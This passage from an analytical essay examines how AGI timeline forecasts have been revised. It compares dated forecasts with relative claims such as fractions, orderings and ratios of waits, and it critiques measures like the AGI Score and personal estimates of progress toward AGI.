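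By August the group had lost some confidence in using a time-horizon threshold to mark the arrival of an automated coder. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, concede that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. Their forecast dates moved only slightly earlier.

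The largest revision came in November, after METR published a study of Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though its researchers would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, convert this into a 1.7-times speed-up due to AI by taking 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

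Everyone who worked on the update now expects a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. In August, Kokotajlo put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50%, and Lifland's median was about 2030. The forecasters give the group's more demanding AGI milestone a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. The 2027 date and Kokotajlo's January median of December 2030 are for different milestones, so the gap of more than three years between them is not a change in his AGI forecast.

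In the November update, extrapolating Anthropic's own figures on how much of its research is automated gives late 2027, and extrapolating employees' estimates of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028. Among runs of the group's main model that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, the median was February 2027, and it was later among runs that also had a plausible speed-up for May. Most of these results depend on METR's estimate or on figures from a single company, so their apparent agreement is not agreement between independent methods.

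Outsiders can't check the most important part of that evidence. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company redacted the key data, saying the data would help its competitors. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up research. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, said some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. She also said the debate most urgently needed far more and better concrete evidence.

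In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, however, Naam uses data released by OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than on benchmarks. On his reading, the length of tasks that OpenAI's systems complete with 80% reliability inside the company grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than these forecasts imply. This doesn't directly contradict METR, which studied a different company and asked about the overall pace of progress, but it is a reason to doubt that the acceleration is as large or as general as the November forecasts assume.

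### What makes a revision a bad sign

A forecaster who never changed their forecast would be ignoring ten years of evidence. But if other people can predict which way the next change will go, the forecaster must be leaving out something already known.

The principle has an exact form. Take a fixed event, such as AGI arriving before 2030, and let p be the probability a forecaster gives it today. If the forecaster is consistent, p equals the average of the probabilities they might hold next year, weighted by how likely they think each one is:

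p(today) = E[p(next year)]

Suppose a forecaster says 30% today and expects next year's evidence to move them to either 50% or 20%. Weighted by their probabilities, the two must average 30%, so the rise has a one-in-three chance and the fall has a two-in-three chance. The forecaster can therefore expect a fall to be more likely than a rise, as long as the rise would be larger. A good forecaster may make several small changes in one direction followed by a big one in the other. But a forecaster who expects to be at 40% next year, on average, should say 40% now.

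The rule applies to the probability of a fixed event, but most published forecasts are medians. As the first section showed, a median drifts later if AGI fails to arrive. We can estimate the size of this drift from the distribution that Ord described, in which Kokotajlo gave AGI about a 10% chance of arriving within a year. After a year without AGI, his median would move to the date at which the original distribution reached 55%. That distribution rises by almost nine percentage points a year around the relevant dates, so the new median would be about seven months later. Over the nine months from April 2025 to January 2026, waiting would explain about five months of drift, but his median moved by about two and a half years. Most of that change needs another explanation, such as the new model or news of slower progress.

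Lifland's earlier record looks worse by this standard. Between 2021 and April 2025, he changed his forecast five times in a row toward earlier dates, by a total of 29 years. Since the passage of time pushes medians later, a run of earlier dates is harder to excuse than a run of later ones. Plausibly, he first gave too little weight to the views of people with short timelines, then corrected this gradually.

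The record can't prove this, however. If AGI is close, anyone who first thought it unlikely must raise their probability until it reaches 100%. They would seem to have updated too slowly even if they had handled every piece of evidence correctly. Telling bad luck from bad forecasting would require the same person's revisions on many questions, including some where the event happened and some where it didn't. The AGI question is still unresolved. Kokotajlo's record isn't an independent second test, because the two men work together, read the same news and have influenced each other.

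Some critics, however, say forecasters updated too late. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the November revisions go in the right direction but that people should have made many of them months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing a faster internal pace. He still puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worries that some people are now overreacting.

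His complaint is partly justified, because the companies' claims were public and METR's study largely confirmed them. But companies have reasons to exaggerate their progress, so a forecaster could reasonably discount their claims until someone else had checked them. How much the forecasts should have moved in November depends on how much METR's researchers learned independently, which is hard to judge while the key evidence remains redacted. The AI Futures Project made a more specific error. In December 2025 it moved its dates later because it expected AI to help less with AI research, and within a year the amount of that help had become its biggest surprise. Lifland and colleagues treat this as a failure of their model but have not yet settled on a cause.

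The surveys are even harder to judge by this rule, because it applies to one person's beliefs and each survey reached a largely different group. The HLMI date has moved earlier all three times, but the first change was only one year. Anyone who saw the 2023 result and bet that the next date would be earlier would have won. So it is reasonable to guess that researchers surveyed today would give a date before 2042, but three changes are too few to estimate how much earlier.

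Short-term accuracy may not show whose revisions to trust. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared people who expected HLMI by 2030 with people who expected it later. Those who expected it later did slightly better at predicting what AI would achieve in 2025, but the difference could be due to chance. People can evidently make similar forecasts for the next year of AI progress and still disagree by decades about AGI.

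## Why might a relative claim be safer than a date?

Forecast dates for AGI have sometimes moved by decades within a few years. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed five groups of forecasters and found that all of them had shortened their estimates and that none of their forecasts seemed especially reliable. A relative claim might be safer because it can depend on fewer unknowns. To name a date, a forecaster must know both how far away AGI is and how fast AI will progress. Some relative claims require knowing only one of these.

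Nobody seems to have published this argument in full, though parts of it have appeared separately, so the steps below are reconstructed from forecasters' practice. *AI is Racing Forward*, a Second Thoughts blog post from before OpenAI fully released its o1 model, points out that when AGI arrives depends on the distance to it as well as the speed of progress. A footnote in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* says that ratios can "cancel out sketchy units".

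### Distance, speed and the wait

Let D be the total distance to AGI, P the part that developers have already covered, and r the speed at which they will cover the rest. The wait is then

T = (D − P) / r

If AGI requires 100 units of progress (D) and 80 are complete (P), it is four years away at a rate (r) of 5 units a year and eight years away at 2.5. The fraction covered, P/D, is 80% in both cases. Someone who can't predict the future rate of progress can therefore still say that 80% is covered, as long as they know D. The argument treats P as known because it lies in the past.

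Now take two milestones, A and B, at distances D_A and D_B along the same path. If progress toward both runs at the same speed, dividing one wait by the other removes r:

T(B) / T(A) = (D_B − P) / (D_A − P)

The gap in years between the milestones, however, does depend on r, because subtracting one wait from the other doesn't cancel it. If progress runs at half the expected speed, the gap doubles, and so does the wait for AGI.

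| Claim | Formula | What the forecaster must know |
|---|---|---|
| Date | (D − P) / r | The distance and the future speed |
| Fraction | P / D | The total distance |
| Order | D_A < D_B | Which milestone is further along the path |
| Ratio of waits | (D_B − P) / (D_A − P) | The positions of both milestones |
| Gap in years | (D_B − D_A) / r | The distance between the milestones and the future speed |
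| Pace | r / reference speed | The future speed |

Order claims are the safest of these. If B lies beyond A on the same path, B comes later whatever the speed of progress, even if that speed changes. Unlike a fraction claim, a pace claim doesn't require any idea of how far away AGI is.

### Turning a fraction into a date

One early relative claim came from Robin Hanson, an economist who had been an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993. In *AI Progress Estimate* (2012), he guessed that his old area of AI had covered 5–10% of the distance to human-level ability over the previous 20 years. Bayesian Investor's *AGI Timelines* (2016) explains that Hanson asked experts about past progress to get their "outside view", a judgment based on a track record rather than a story about what will happen next. Researchers with 20 years in a field have watched its progress, but to give a date they have to predict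 something nobody has seen.

Hanson also needed a speed to estimate when human-level AI would arrive. He thought it was at least a century away, and perhaps many centuries, "at current rates of progress". His 5–10% estimate implies 200 to 400 years for the whole distance at that speed, or 180 to 380 years from 2012. But the same estimate could be right and the wait about 38 to 48 years if the speed had started doubling every ten years in 2012.

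AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* did the same calculation for human-level AI (HLAI) with answers from two surveys. It assumed that progress would continue at the average rate respondents had seen so far, and that human-level AI would arrive when the median subfield reached human level. The answers Hanson had collected from about 15 experts implied a median wait of 372 years from 2020. Answers from the 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers implied 36 years, or 142 years counting only those with at least 20 years in their subfield.

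Both assumptions are doubtful. In the 2016 survey, 67% of respondents said that progress in their subfield was accelerating, so by their own account the average past rate was too low to project forward. Bayesian Investor objects to using the median subfield, because success in one subfield can make others obsolete, as neural networks seemed to be doing to genetic algorithms. In that case, the distance to AGI could be much shorter than most researchers' experience suggested, and knowing the future speed of progress would not have corrected that error.

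### An example with time horizons

Suppose the best model has a time horizon of 16 hours, and the two milestones are horizons of a work-month (167 hours) and a work-year (2,000 hours). Reaching them takes log₂(167/16) = 3.4 and log₂(2,000/16) = 7.0 doublings. The waits below use doubling times of 89 days and 207 days, which are close to METR's estimates for recent models and for the whole period since 2019.

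| Milestone | Doublings away | Wait at 89 days a doubling | Wait at 207 days a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work-month | 3.4 | about 300 days | about 700 days |
| Work-year | 7.0 | about 620 days | about 1,440 days |

The choice of doubling time changes both waits by a factor of 2.3. The wait for the work-year is less than two years if the doubling time is 89 days and almost four if it is 207. But the wait for the work-year is 2.06 times the wait for the work-month in both columns, and would be at any other constant doubling time, so someone who can't choose between 89 and 207 days can still predict that ratio.

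The gap between the milestones is about 320 days in one case and 740 in the other, so it also varies by a factor of 2.3.

The ratio depends on the models' current horizon. It would be 1.8 from a horizon of 8 hours and 2.5 from 32 hours. It rises as models approach the work-month because the shorter wait shrinks toward zero while the longer one does not. A claim about the ratio is therefore incomplete unless it gives the date from which both waits are measured.

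### What if the pace changes?

The speed cancels only if it is the same over the whole path. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the wait for the work-year is only about 1.7 times the wait for the work-month. If each takes 10% longer, the ratio is about 2.5. The length of the first doubling still cancels in both cases, so a forecaster doesn't need to know how fast progress is now, but does need to know how its speed will change, which may be just as hard.

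Dwarkesh Patel (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025) gave even odds that AI would do a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and even odds that it would learn on the job as well as a human in any white-collar role by 2032. Measured from June 2025 to the end of each year, the waits are 3.5 and 7.5 years, a ratio of 2.1. A commenter who had helped write *AI 2027* put the tax milestone in early 2028 and human-like learning at the end of that year, a ratio of about 1.3. The commenter expected progress to accelerate once AI could outperform human programmers, so that an advance that seemed likely to come in 2032 would arrive within months. The two roughly agreed about the earlier milestone but differed by four years on the later one, mostly because they disagreed about acceleration.

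Patel also gives a reason to expect a slowdown. The computation used to train leading models had been growing more than fourfold a year, and he argues that this growth cannot continue after about 2030 because chips, electricity and money are limited. Progress would then have to come mostly from better algorithms. A slowdown in 2030 would delay a milestone due in 2032 but not one due in 2028, so the ratio of the longer wait to the shorter one would rise.

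There are serious arguments for both a lower ratio and a higher one. A claim about which milestone comes first would hold in either case, as long as both milestones are on the same path.

### What if the distance is the main unknown?

The case for fraction claims is strongest when speed is the main unknown. To see how much this matters, take logarithms of the formula for the wait:

log T = log(D − P) − log r

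Suppose a forecaster's errors in the logarithms of the remaining distance and the speed are independent, with standard deviations of 1.0 and 0.5. The error in the logarithm of the wait then has a standard deviation of √(1.0² + 0.5²) = 1.12. With natural logarithms, the true wait will typically be within a factor of about 3.1 of the estimate. If the forecaster knew the exact speed of future progress, the standard deviation would fall to 1.0, or a factor of 2.7, so removing the speed from the problem barely helps.

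If we swap the two errors, knowing the speed reduces the total error from 1.12 to 0.5, or from a factor of 3.1 to 1.6. So whether a fraction is much safer than a date depends on which unknown is larger.

For time horizons, the distance to the threshold is probably more uncertain than the doubling time. According to *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, METR and others have favored a horizon of one month as the threshold for automating labor, while the AI Futures Project has considered thresholds from about three years to 125 years. Starting from a horizon of 16 hours, one work-month is 3.4 doublings away, three work-years are 8.6, and 125 work-years are 13.9. The largest distance is four times the smallest, whereas the two doubling times in the example differ by a factor of 2.3. The comparison is rough, partly because the longer thresholds are for an 80% success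 rate, at which today's horizons are shorter. Correcting for this would widen the range of distances further.

Forecasters may also misjudge the distance for a more general reason. Second Thoughts argues that people mostly test AI on tasks with clear boundaries and right answers, which are also the easiest tasks to train it on. The post imagines a robot that wins Olympic gold in skiing, gymnastics and swimming. It may seem about to win everything, but it has never faced an opponent or worked with a teammate. The post's examples of work that AI could not yet do include managing a class of young children and troubleshooting an underperforming team. One reader replied that these were mostly problems of access and permission, which existing technology could solve. That reader was looking at the same systems but judged the distance to be shorter.

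The distance to AGI can also appear to grow as AI improves. Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox* acknowledges that AI keeps doing things soon after people confidently said it wouldn't for a long time, but still expects AGI to take decades. Suppose developers have covered 60 of an estimated 100 units, then cover another 20 and discover in the process that the total is really 130. The fraction covered has risen only from 60% to 62%, despite rapid progress. Anyone who had relied on the original 60% would have expected AGI much too soon.

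Even a fairly precise fraction leaves a lot of uncertainty about the wait. If we are 80% of the way to AGI, give or take 5 points, then between 15% and 25% of the distance remains, so at the same speed AGI could be three years away or five. The same 5-point error matters less at 50%, where the longest possible wait is only 1.2 times the shortest, and more at 90%, where it is three times the shortest. Fractions therefore become less useful for predicting the wait as AGI gets closer, unless they also become more precise.

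Finally, a fraction requires a scale on which equal steps represent equal progress. A model with a 16-hour horizon is 0.8% of the way to 2,000 hours if we count hours, but 59% of the way if we count doublings from one minute. The same essay on measurement argues that no existing measure of AI has equal steps, but that measures usually rank models in roughly the right order. This is another advantage of order claims, since stretching or compressing the scale doesn't change which of two points comes first.

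### Safer, or only harder to score?

A relative claim may also seem safe because nobody can show that it was wrong. For example, if another ten years passed without AGI, Chen could still defend his estimate that OpenAI had come 80% of the way by saying that the last 20% was the hardest part.

The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company’s code* (2026) reports Brockman's figure for code alongside his estimate that AGI is "70-80% there." Only the first percentage could be checked. Brockman acknowledged that the share of code is hard to measure, but someone with access to OpenAI's records could at least choose a counting rule and apply it. No records would let anyone measure how much of the distance to AGI has been covered.

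A forecast with a deadline can still be hard to score. In a discussion of *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, one person planned to score a speech transcription forecast as false because AI did not yet match the best human transcribers. Another pointed out that the question required only the level of a typical human, which they thought AI had already passed. The result depended on a single word in the question, and a claim like "70-80% there" has no such wording to check.

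Scoring lets forecasters find out how good they are. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* reports that about 70% of predictions in a set of AI questions did better than a forecast that spreads its probability evenly over the possible answers. Their average score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all resolved questions of the same type on Metaculus. The AI questions may have been harder, so the comparison doesn't prove that people are worse at forecasting AI. But nobody could make even this comparison for a collection of statements like Chen's, because they can't be scored.

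Forecasters could make relative claims scoreable with a few additions:

- For an order claim, they should define a test for each milestone, state a probability, and say what happens if neither milestone has arrived by some distant date. The claim can then be scored as soon as one of them arrives.
- For a ratio of waits, they should give a starting date and a range. Suppose the claim is that the wait for a work-year horizon will be 1.7 to 2.5 times the wait for a work-month horizon. If the work-month arrives on day 400, the claim now predicts that the work-year will arrive between days 680 and 1,000.
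- For a fraction claim, they should publish the scale, both of its end points and the rule for placing a system on it. They should also predict something that will happen before AGI, such as which abilities will appear between 80% and 90%. Otherwise, nobody can check the fraction until AGI has arrived and the total distance is known.
- For a pace claim, they should name the reference and list the events in it that they will compare with reality.

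These additions remove some of the apparent safety of relative claims. They also expose claims that are safe only because they rule out very little. In 1957, "AGI will arrive after AI that can beat the world chess champion" was a very safe claim about order, but it didn't help with planning. A fair comparison between a relative claim and a date has to consider how much each one rules out.

### Ord's alternative: keep the date and widen it

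A forecaster can also make a date safer by giving a wider range. Ord recommends this in *Broad Timelines* for two reasons. Informed people disagree so much that a narrow forecast implies one's peers have almost no chance of seeing the matter more clearly, and many of those peers have broad distributions themselves.

The disagreement he describes is large. In early 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expected that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027, and said that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would almost certainly exist by 2030. The median estimate of Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, for the full automation of remote work was 2045. Yet when Erdil, Kokotajlo and Cotra each gave a full probability distribution in 2023 for when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs, the three overlapped considerably. Ord suggests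 that averaging them would be a reasonable approach. Kokotajlo's more recent 80% interval and Ord's own, both given in the first section, also span decades.

Such wide ranges are still useful for decisions. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have an effect, and that transformative AI has about a one-in-five chance of arriving within that time. The risk of being too late therefore reduces the book's expected value by only about a fifth. A claim like "We are 80% of the way there" would not have helped him decide, because the remaining 20% could take two years or twenty.

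The drawback is that an interval as wide as Ord's, from three years to a hundred, is almost as hard to refute as a fraction. But people can score a distribution gradually, because each deadline that passes adds a little evidence about which forecast is better. Suppose one forecaster gives AGI a 28% chance of arriving by January 2029 and another gives it 10%. If it hasn't arrived by then, the first gave that outcome 72% and the second gave it 90%, which favors the second by 1.25 to one. If it has arrived, the result favors the first by 2.8 to one.

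Ord also concedes that he doesn't yet know the best way to explain a distribution to people who don't think in probabilities. He suggests telling them that leading forecasters can't rule out transformative AI before 2030 and think it will probably arrive before 2040.

Wide date ranges can also hide how two milestones are related, which a relative claim would make clear. In the time-horizon example, a forecaster who was unsure of the doubling time might predict the work-month in 300 to 700 days and the work-year in 620 to 1,440 days. A model must reach a horizon of 167 hours before it reaches 2,000, so the work-year can't come first, but a reader might miss this because the ranges overlap. The forecaster could prevent this misunderstanding by adding that the wait for the work-year should be about twice the wait for the work-month, whatever the doubling time, as long as it stays constant.

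## Can anyone say what fraction of the way to AGI has been covered?

Estimating what fraction of the way a field has come requires a scale with two end points, and for a long time the only scale available was an expert's own sense of their field. Robin Hanson kept asking experts for that judgment after he had published his own. Between 2012 and 2017, he asked roughly 15 researchers, mostly people he met at conferences and workshops, how far their subfield had come in the past twenty years compared with how far it had to go to reach human-level abilities. He wanted them to judge the subfield as people had defined it twenty years earlier, because they might otherwise redraw its boundaries around whatever had worked since, making every subfield seem to have done well.

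### What researchers said about their own fields

Most of the answers were 10% or less. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* lists them by subfield. The table below gives a selection, and its last column extrapolates each at a constant rate of progress, as the previous section did with Hanson's own estimate.

| Year asked | Expert | Subfield | Covered in 20 years | Years left at that speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
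| 2012 | Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | 5% | 380 |
| 2012 | Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 10% | 180 |
| 2013 | Wendy Hall | Computer-assisted training | under 1% | over 1,980 |
| 2013 | Claire Cardie | Natural language processing | 20% | 80 |
| 2014 | Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | under 1% | over 1,980 |
| 2015 | Francesca Rossi | Constraint reasoning | 10% | 180 |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Language | 10% | 180 |
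| 2016 | Jeff Legault | Robotics | 5% | 380 |
| 2017 | Thore Husfeldt | Explanations people can understand | under 0.5% | over 3,980 |

AI Impacts used the full set of answers to derive a median wait of 372 years from 2020. That figure looks oddly precise, but it is what a single answer of 5% given in 2012 implies.

Low answers were understandable at the time. The most impressive demonstration Hanson saw at a 2012 conference was a program that described short videos in sentences. Human judges found that only 27% of the sentences were true of the video and 8% described something important in it.

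Language is the best place to check the answers, because so much has happened there since. Computers would reach human level in 2093 at the speed Cardie described, and in 2196 at the speed Kautz described. But *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared OpenAI's GPT-5 with a well-educated adult and gave it full marks for reading and writing. The work on language isn't finished, though. The paper also gave GPT-5 no marks for avoiding made-up facts, and in 2014 Peter Norvig, who broadly agreed with Cardie, had singled out deeper question answering as a problem with far to go. Still, Cardie's answer implied that the field would be only 32% of the way to human level in 2025, which is hard to believe when its programs can read a long document and write a competent essay about it.

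This doesn't prove that Cardie's 20% was wrong. If it was right and GPT-5 did reach human level, the field covered one percentage point a year for the twenty years before 2013 and almost seven a year for the next twelve. Kautz's 10% would require a bigger change, from half a point a year to ten. Either the experts underestimated how far the field had come or progress sped up enormously, and nobody had a scale for language that could show which. Kautz had at least noticed progress speeding up in the previous five years, as had Legault in robotics, but Rossi thought her own field was slowing down.

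### The same question in a larger survey

AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers a more careful version of the question in 2016. Each respondent named the area they had worked in longest. They then estimated what fraction of the distance the area had covered from where it stood when they started to where software would have roughly human-level abilities at its tasks. AI Impacts divided each person's years in the area by this fraction to get the total time required, then subtracted the years already worked to get the years remaining. It used 107 of the 111 responses and left out people who said their area had already reached human level.

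| Time in the area | Respondents | Median implied year |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 years | 69 | 2044 |
| At least 10 years | 38 | 2106 |
| At least 20 years | 8 | 2162 |
| Everyone | 107 | 2056 |

The most experienced researchers gave answers that imply by far the latest date, 2162. That figure is shaky because there were only eight of them, but the same pattern appears when researchers are split at ten years of experience.

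Researchers with more experience may forecast later dates without being more pessimistic. Suppose a field covered half a point a year for fifteen years and then three points a year for five, and now stands at 22.5 points out of 100. A researcher who has been there for all twenty years correctly reports that the field has covered 22.5% of the distance, which implies another 69 years at the same average pace. A colleague who arrived five years ago, when the field stood at 7.5, has seen it cover 15 of the remaining 92.5 points, or 16%, which implies another 26 years. They agree about every fact, but only the veteran's average includes the slow years. Which of them will be right about the date depends on whether the recent speed lasts.

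This is a problem for using experienced researchers' fractions as an outside view. Hanson questioned only people with at least twenty years in their field. If progress has recently accelerated, their average is the most out of date, unless the acceleration is a temporary burst, in which case they are the best people to ask.

The 2016 survey also contained what looks like a confirmation. Some respondents had to say directly how many years it would take to reach an even chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and their median answer was 40 years. That also gives 2056. (The better-known 2061 also draws on the other version of the question.)

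These two methods should probably have given different years, even though I would expect two good methods to agree. The calculation from fractions assumes a constant speed, while most respondents saw progress accelerating. If they expected this to continue, the year they named directly should have been earlier than 2056. But HLMI requires machines to do every task, and the calculation only estimates when the typical area reaches human level, which is a reason for the direct answer to be later. These errors might have cancelled out. Also, since 2056 lies between 2044 and 2106, a survey with more veterans would have produced a later year from the fractions, and the two years would not have matched.

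### A test with a score out of 100

The AGI Score that Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2025 is the most serious attempt to replace expert impressions with a test. It uses the first section's ten-capability definition of AGI, which Yoshua Bengio helped write, and compares AI with a well-educated adult. The ten capabilities are based on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which groups human mental abilities whose test results tend to go together. Most major intelligence tests for people draw on this theory. Each capability is worth ten points, and an AI that scores 100 counts as AGI.

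| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Points GPT-5 still lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | 4 |
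| Speed | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Total | 27 | 57 | 43 |

On-the-spot reasoning means solving unfamiliar problems, such as working out an unstated rule from feedback. Memory storage, on which GPT-5 scored zero, means learning something and keeping it. For example, a user might show a model the draft of a novel and ask it the next day, in a new conversation, how the draft ended.

This is better than asking people how far they think AI has come, because the end point is fixed in advance and anyone can try the tasks on a model and dispute the scores. The designers avoided tying the score to particular datasets, since companies can train models on those. But graders therefore have to use some judgment, and two of them may give the same model different scores.

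The points a model has gained are little help in predicting when later models will gain the rest. GPT-5 came out about two and a half years after GPT-4 and scored 30 points more. At that rate, the other 43 points would take about three and a half years, until early 2029. But ten of the 30 points came from vision and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored nothing because it couldn't process images or sound in these tests. More than half of the missing points, 23 of 43, are in memory storage, memory retrieval and speed. GPT-5 scored no higher than GPT-4 in any of these, so extrapolating each ability separately would imply that AI will never reach 100.

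Scores for newer models would help settle which extrapolation is better, but in August 2026 the project page kept by Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. GPT-6 Astra, the model that might affect the argument most, therefore has no official AGI Score. In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues thought it unlikely that any model would reach 100% within a year, mainly because models made up facts and could not keep learning.

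### One set of results, several percentages

Adding up the scores for the ten abilities assumes that strength in one can make up for weakness in another. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, rejects this assumption because excelling at calculus doesn't make a mind general if it can't form memories. He keeps the ten scores but averages them differently.

The ordinary, or arithmetic, mean adds n scores and divides by n. The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the nth root:

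G = (s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ)^(1/n)

If a model scores 90% on one ability and 10% on another, the arithmetic mean is 50% and the geometric mean is 30%. The gap between the two means widens as the scores become more uneven. Fourati also considers a family of averages ranging from the arithmetic mean to the harmonic mean, which is even more sensitive to low scores. He prefers to average the results across that range.

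GPT-5 scores 58% by the arithmetic mean, 24% by Fourati's preferred measure and 16% by the geometric mean. (Fourati's starting figures total one point more than the published 57%.) The same performance on the same tasks puts AI more than halfway to AGI or less than a fifth of the way, depending on the measure.

The 16% is much less solid than the 58%. GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage, so the product of its ten scores is zero, and so is their true geometric mean. Fourati therefore replaces any zero with 10⁻⁶, which he describes as a minimal detectable competence. The tests don't determine how small that number should be, and the 16% depends heavily on it.

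| Score substituted for the zero | Geometric mean for GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| 0.000001% | about 10% |
| 0.0001% | about 16% |
| 1% | about 39% |

The published 16% comes from using a floor of 10⁻⁶ on a scale from 0 to 1. Fourati's own formula puts scores on a scale from 0 to 100, where the same floor is a hundred times smaller relative to full marks and gives about 10%. The floor also affects his preferred measure, which would rise from 24% to about 36% with a floor of 1%.

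Fourati defends the lower numbers by comparing them with results on hard reasoning tests. GPT-5 scored 10% to 18%, depending on the version, on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. GPT-4 scored about 6% on another difficult test, close to the 7% it gets on his preferred measure. I don't find this persuasive, because test designers choose how hard their questions are. Harder or easier questions would have changed the percentages without changing how close either model was to AGI.

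His argument about bottlenecks is stronger. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that their total could mislead, and give the example of an AI that scores 90% overall but can't store memories, much like a person with amnesia. They recommend publishing all ten scores instead of the total alone.

The choice of average also determines how much an advance raises the score. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% on memory storage and is otherwise identical. Its overall score would rise from 58% to 61% by the arithmetic mean, but from 16% to about 55% by the geometric mean. A company that solved part of the memory problem could truthfully report either that it had made little progress or that it had covered almost half of the remaining distance.

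Equal weighting is also a choice. Reynolds (2025) argues in *From Checklists to Clusters* that some abilities matter more to general intelligence than others, and suggests basing the weights partly on research on people. In his illustration, reasoning counts for 14% and speed for 6%, which would give GPT-5 a score of about 64%. This is strange because one of his main complaints is that equal weighting is too lenient on models without long-term memory. But his example gives memory storage a weight of only 7%, so lacking it lowers GPT-5's score less than it does under equal weighting.

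Reynolds's other objection is that testing a model once can't distinguish a lasting ability from one that depends on what is in the model's context at the time. If a model scores 70% on reasoning today and 30% on similar problems tomorrow, after the evaluator has closed the session, it is unclear which score should count. He proposes testing again after a delay and without outside aids. This would probably lower some of GPT-5's scores, but nobody has published results from such a retest.

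These disputes do not undermine the ten separate scores. Everyone involved accepts that GPT-5 was excellent at mathematics and had no lasting memory, but they disagree about how to combine those results into one number. The separate scores are more informative about how far AI has come than a single number is. They are also easier to test, because someone can predict when memory storage will first score above zero.

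### The personal estimates

Greg Brockman gave his "70-80% there" estimate when asked whether he agreed with Jensen Huang that AGI had already arrived. In the full interview with Kantrowitz, he said that where to draw the line was then more a "vibe" than a science. He said AI was already far better than people at many tasks but still failed at some basic ones. He expected AGI within a couple of years, in the form of a system that could do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. That definition leaves out physical work and anything else done away from a screen, and Brockman didn't explain how he got from it to 70% or 80%.

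In September 2026, about five months after Brockman's estimate of 70% to 80%, Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that he personally believes OpenAI has achieved AGI, though he left users to decide whether Astra qualifies. OpenAI was founded in December 2015, so if it had covered 70% to 80% of the way by April 2026, the rest should have taken between two and a half and four and a half years at its average speed. Progress may have sped up, or Brockman may have lowered his standard for AGI or underestimated in April how far along the company was. Without a scale, nobody, including Brockman, can tell which explanation is right.

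Mark Chen's figure of about 80% appeared in the TIME interview weeks before Brockman's announcement. Two leaders of the same company, who could see the same unreleased models, therefore differed on whether a fifth of the distance remained. Infobae calls Chen's number an internal estimate and sets it beside OpenAI's economic definition of AGI. In the TIME interview, Sam Altman instead said that the ability closest to AGI was inventing new things, and that he expected Astra to be the company's first model to do that in a significant way. Chen may have had either idea of AGI in mind, or another.

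Alan D. Thompson, a consultant who advises companies and governments on AI, has for years published a running estimate of progress to AGI, as a percentage. His *Alan’s conservative countdown to AGI* stood at 92% in March 2025 and 98% in July 2026. He publishes a reason for each increase. His definition of AGI requires a physical body, and his tests include making a cup of coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen and assembling IKEA furniture, so most of the recent increases are for progress in robotics.

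Thompson's entry for 98% shows how he decides. It credits a Google DeepMind system for controlling humanoid robots, which had success rates of 92% at unscrewing a light bulb, 36% at screwing one in, and 40% at sealing a plastic bag. Thompson acknowledges that this is below human reliability and that the furniture test remains open. Still, the results show much more progress than Aaron Dollar's 2014 answer would suggest, which implied that robotic grasping needed about two thousand more years.

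Thompson's countdown entered six robotics announcements in a row at 97%, including a plan by Google and Boston Dynamics to work together, then moved to 98% for the seventh. No rule explains the difference. His end point also varies. In one place he defines AGI as performing at the level of a median human, and in another as being at least as good as any human in practically every field, which is a much higher standard. In the summer of 2025, his countdown stood at 94%, while Hendrycks and colleagues' test would have put the best model at 57%, even though he also required physical skills that their test leaves out.

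| Estimate | Date | What 100% means | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues, 57% | 2025 | A well-educated adult's mental abilities | Scores on ten abilities, equally weighted |
| Brockman, 70–80% | April 2026 | Almost any intellectual task on a computer | Personal judgment |
| Thompson, 98% | July 2026 | A median human, including physical skills | Personal judgment of published advances |
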